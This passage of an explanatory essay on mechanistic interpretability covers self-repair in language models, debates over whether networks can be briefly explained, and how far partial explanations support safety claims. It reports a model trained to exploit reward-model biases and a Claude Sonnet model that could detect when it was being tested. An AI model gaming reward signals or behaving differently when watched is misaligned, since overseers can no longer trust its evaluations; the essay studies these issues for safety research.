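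Lindsey and colleagues found both in a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score responses during reinforcement learning. The model also exploited biases that training had never rewarded it for exploiting, such as an alleged preference for poems followed by a rhyme about the poem. One group of features, active in every conversation with a user, contributed to all the behaviours the researchers traced. Suppressing these features cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48 to 12 per cent.

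Another supposed bias, which training had rewarded directly, was a preference for chocolate in recipes. When the researchers asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The shared features influenced this answer only weakly, less than features for things like herbs did. Besides the general mechanism, training had apparently built a specific link from recipes to chocolate. Even so, suppressing the shared features changed the answer to "vegetables".

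### Backups and self-repair

Yeast growing in a rich laboratory medium can survive the deletion of any one of about four-fifths of its genes. Sometimes a duplicate gene or a different pathway does the missing gene's job. Organisms suffer mutations and damage, so a backup can improve fitness. A language model runs on the same undamaged weights every time it is used, so this reason for having backups doesn't apply. But experiments have found that models often compensate when researchers disable one of their parts, a phenomenon called self-repair.

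In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion weights from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally (baseball). They then replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt and measured how much the score of the model's preferred token changed.

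Their analysis depends on two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is the amount that the layer's own output adds to the token's final score. The total effect is the change in the score when researchers replace that output and let all the later layers respond. The total effect should normally be at least as large, because replacing a layer's output may also disrupt the layers that use it. But for most prompts and layers it was smaller. The difference gives a measure of self-repair:

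self-repair = actual change in score − change expected from the direct effect alone

If a part adds 0.5 to a score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Disabling a middle layer produced the strongest response, with later layers restoring about 70 per cent of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads. Some of the recovery came from other attention layers. When the researchers disabled attention layer 18 on one prompt, layer 20 contributed more. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally reduce the leading token's score but reduced it less when the attention layer promoting that token was disabled.

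Earlier researchers had suspected that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards it for working without them. This model was a good test because its developers had not used dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent itself may occasionally break parts of the network during training, which would make backups useful then, but they did not test this.

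Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on ordinary text by disabling attention heads one at a time in several families of models. They used a million tokens for the Pythia and GPT-2 models and fewer for the others. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model predicted the correct token better without the head.

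Some of the repair happened in heads that had no attention or MLP layer after them. It came from normalisation, a step that divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to its length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which raises the remaining scores. If r is the old divisor divided by the new one, the result is:

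change in score = (r − 1) × original score + r × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and r is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, although no other part has taken over the head's work. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, and advise treating this figure as a rough indication. This part of self-repair is a by-product in the biological sense, since normalisation would have the same effect whether or not backups were useful.

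Other repair came from neurons that had been counteracting the head's effect and did so less when the head was disabled. In a 7-billion-weight Llama model, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer often made up for a tenth of one head's effect. Different neurons did this on different prompts, so researchers can't make one fixed list of a head's backups.

The heads that complete the sentence about John giving Mary a drink suggest another source of redundancy. Some of them normally copy the name "Mary", and others start doing so only when researchers disable the first group. But these apparent backups also copy names in other texts when no heads are disabled. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the copying, and that the earliest one to detect that it's needed does it, so later heads no longer detect the need. This can't be true of every mechanism, and they report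 informally that induction heads don't seem to have such backups.

More recent work has found that layers partly undo each other's output even when researchers don't intervene on the model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven families of open models, neighbouring layers tended to add vectors that partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first one added. Layers further apart did not show this pattern.

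The pattern was absent early in the training of OLMo, an open model with published checkpoints, and appeared about a fifth of the way through pretraining, so it isn't built into the architecture. Patrawala and colleagues checked that one layer was responding to the other by changing the strength of the first layer's contribution. The next layer opposed that contribution more when they doubled it and less when they reduced it. The next layer also reversed some directions almost completely while reinforcing others.

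They suggest that a layer writes several possible features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context. For example, at the token "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. They did not test this explanation directly. This correction also can't account for all self-repair, since GPT-2 models repair themselves but don't show this pattern between neighbouring layers.

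These results complicate two common methods, reading features from a layer and disabling parts of the model. The next layer may remove a feature that researchers find in one layer, so finding it doesn't establish that the model used it. Disabling a part can make it look less important than it was, because backups can compensate for it. Disabling several parts together would expose more of these backups, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

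### How short can an explanation be?

Explanations in biology are often partial because organisms are complicated and hard to measure. Models are also complicated but far easier to measure, so there is less reason to expect our understanding of them to stay partial. However, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that a trained network's complexity may rule out any short account of it.

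They compare noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparable list for Go. They think Go needs a huge number of rules, and that the ones left out of any short list would still matter a great deal. Suppose skill at a game depends on a million rules, and the tenth most important contributes a tenth as much as the first, the hundredth a hundredth as much, and so on. The top ten rules would then provide 20 per cent of the total, the top thousand 52 per cent, and the top 100,000 only 84 per cent.

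Recognising objects and using language are probably more like Go, because the world is full of separate facts. Balloons may be made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. No general principle implies these facts, so a network has to store them. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that the compact explanation of a network is its objective, learning rule and architecture, which fit into a few pages of code. Knowing these also lets engineers build variants for new tasks. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that "nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent". Biderman and colleagues similarly value an account of training because it covers every model the process produces.

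The main weakness of this position is that a training recipe leaves out what people often want to know about a particular model. The same code and data produced five networks that added with five different sets of frequencies. Nobody could have learned from the training code that Claude 3.5 Haiku would describe one method of addition and use another. Also, even if a network is impossible to summarise as a whole, some of its parts, such as the rotated curve that tracks line length, can have short explanations.

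Lillicrap and Kording propose that a good description of a network should let programmers build it without training, which is a demanding test. The formula for modular addition comes close to passing, although that task can be done without a network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a network's measured complexity typically falls during grokking, as a general solution replaces memorised examples. Training therefore sometimes produces a solution shorter than a list of cases. Lillicrap and Kording accept that researchers may one day understand trained networks, and want to know which properties would make this possible.

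### Description and the microprocessor

Lindsey and colleagues accept that a faithful account of even a simple response may be extremely long, but they call interpretability a "pre-paradigmatic" field that is still looking for the right concepts. They point out that descriptive work came before many of biology's theoretical advances. On this view, researchers should collect well-tested examples and improve their instruments. They expect to replace their own methods with significantly different ones.

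Lindsey and colleagues' strongest argument for their method is that it helps researchers come up with hypotheses. A simple classifier can often test whether a model represents a planned rhyme, but only after someone has thought to look for one. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise its rhymes but found that it planned them. They say that when the method works, someone with practice can often spot the key mechanisms in an attribution graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two, though testing it may take longer.

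Researchers may collect accurate descriptions that explain very little. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers designed the chip, so anyone can check the results against its known design.

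One method was to disable each transistor in turn. Some transistors were necessary for one game but not for the other two. Each of these performs only a small step in some basic operation that the game happens to need, though a researcher who knew nothing about computers might have called one a "Donkey Kong transistor". The activity of some transistors was also related to the brightness of the image on the screen, much as the activity of some brain cells is related to what an animal sees. Neither result revealed how the chip processes instructions.

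An attention head whose removal damages one grammatical ability could mislead researchers in the same way. The best way to guard against this is again to predict the particular wrong answer an intervention will cause, as with the swapped addition feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Someone who understood an adding circuit in the chip could change one of its inputs and predict the new sum, but a label like "Donkey Kong transistor" doesn't allow such predictions.

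Interpretability researchers have a great advantage over biologists. McGrath and colleagues note that researchers know a network's causal structure with certainty, down to each weight, and can read every value and make long series of changes quickly. They can also rerun a prompt with one number altered, while a biologist can never return a brain to exactly its previous state. This access makes good experiments easy to run, but researchers still have to decide which ones to do. Jonas and Kording had the same kind of access to their chip, and their methods still failed to explain it. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) raises the same problem for artificial networks, where complete knowledge of the connections, activity and training still leaves open what it would mean to understand them.

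### Starting from the top, or from a practical task

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that the search for mechanisms rests on the mistaken assumption that complex systems can readily be explained in terms of their smallest parts. They think researchers should start with the behaviour and large-scale properties of the whole, as weather forecasters do when they work with pressure and temperature instead of following individual molecules. A researcher working from the top down might look for an overall pattern of activity that distinguishes honest answers from dishonest ones, without first identifying which circuit produces it.

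Hendrycks and Hiscott were responding in part to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had written that something like an MRI scan for AI might be possible within five to ten years. They also mention a March 2025 decision at Google DeepMind, which their newsletter describes as giving mechanistic interpretability a lower priority. The version on AI Frontiers' website mentions only sparse autoencoders. This narrower statement supports their view less strongly, because one tool can fail without the whole approach failing.

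The comparison with weather is limited, as Lillicrap and Kording pointed out for brains. Temperature summarises a gas well because its molecules are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas training stores different information in each neuron's connections. A summary of a model's activity could therefore leave out the information that matters for an unusual prompt. Top-down work also requires choosing the right property to measure. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress on line breaking until an attribution graph showed them what to look for. This doesn't count against the milder proposal in *Interpretability through two lenses*, which would keep the study of parts.

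Neel Nanda, who worked on the self-repair study, leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It now chooses problems that bear on making advanced AI safe and measures progress on proxy tasks, practical tests that stand in for the real problem. It also advises researchers to try simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading a model's chain of thought, and to develop new ones only if these fail.

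Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could sometimes detect when it was being tested. Tests are useless if a model behaves well only while being tested. Researchers can make the model treat a test as a real situation by steering it, which means adding a chosen vector to its activations. Nanda reports that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods. This result is useful even if nobody fully understands how the model recognises tests.

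The strongest objection to this approach is that nobody can foresee the uses of a basic discovery. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had developed them. Methods that do well on proxy tasks with today's models also may not help with later ones. But the first objection holds only if some basic research leads to such discoveries, and it doesn't help researchers tell which research will. The pragmatic team can at least find out fairly soon when a method has failed.

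These positions conflict less than their wording suggests. Researchers use training dynamics, mechanisms, overall patterns and practical tests to answer different questions. For example, a researcher who wants to remove one harmful behaviour may need only a steering vector. The disagreement matters most when someone wants assurance that a model contains no dangerous mechanism.

### What partial explanations can show about safety

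Finding a dangerous mechanism and confirming it by experiment is strong evidence that a model is dangerous, but finding a harmless mechanism is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because other mechanisms may produce the same output. In the chocolate recipe example, a researcher who had found only the general mechanism for exploiting biases might have thought it explained every case and missed the special link from recipes to chocolate.

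How much a failed search should reassure us depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose we think that there is a 20 per cent chance that a model contains a certain dangerous mechanism, and that the search never raises a false alarm. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(exists, given no finding) = 0.2 × P(miss) / (0.2 × P(miss) + 0.8)

| Chance that the search would find an existing mechanism | Probability that it exists after a search finds nothing |
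|---|---|
| 25% | 16% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 95% | 1.2% |

The 25 per cent in the first row is an invented detection rate, not the share of prompts on which Lindsey and colleagues gained insight. They wrote in March 2025 that failing to find problems would be only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. They also consider the gaps in their understanding too large for them to guarantee that powerful models are safe.

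Repeating the search helps only if the repetitions can fail for different reasons. Ten independent searches that each had a 25 per cent chance of success would have a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But if the method can't trace mechanisms that depend on attention patterns, it will miss one all ten times. Self-repair causes a similar problem when developers try to remove a harmful mechanism. The behaviour may stop in their tests but return on other prompts, where different parts of the model can produce it.

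Developers can estimate a method's detection rate by planting hidden behaviours in models and asking researchers to find them without being told what they are. The estimate could be too high if planted behaviours are easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Weight-sparse models might also make a search more complete, if the results carry over to the dense models people use.

Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to deep and reliable understanding of what AI models are thinking. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a discussion of the podcast, quotes him as saying that researchers won't understand models well enough to give "robust guarantees", but that interpretability is already useful for safety. A method that finds half of all dangerous mechanisms would be worth using alongside behavioural tests and monitoring,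 as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof that a model has none.
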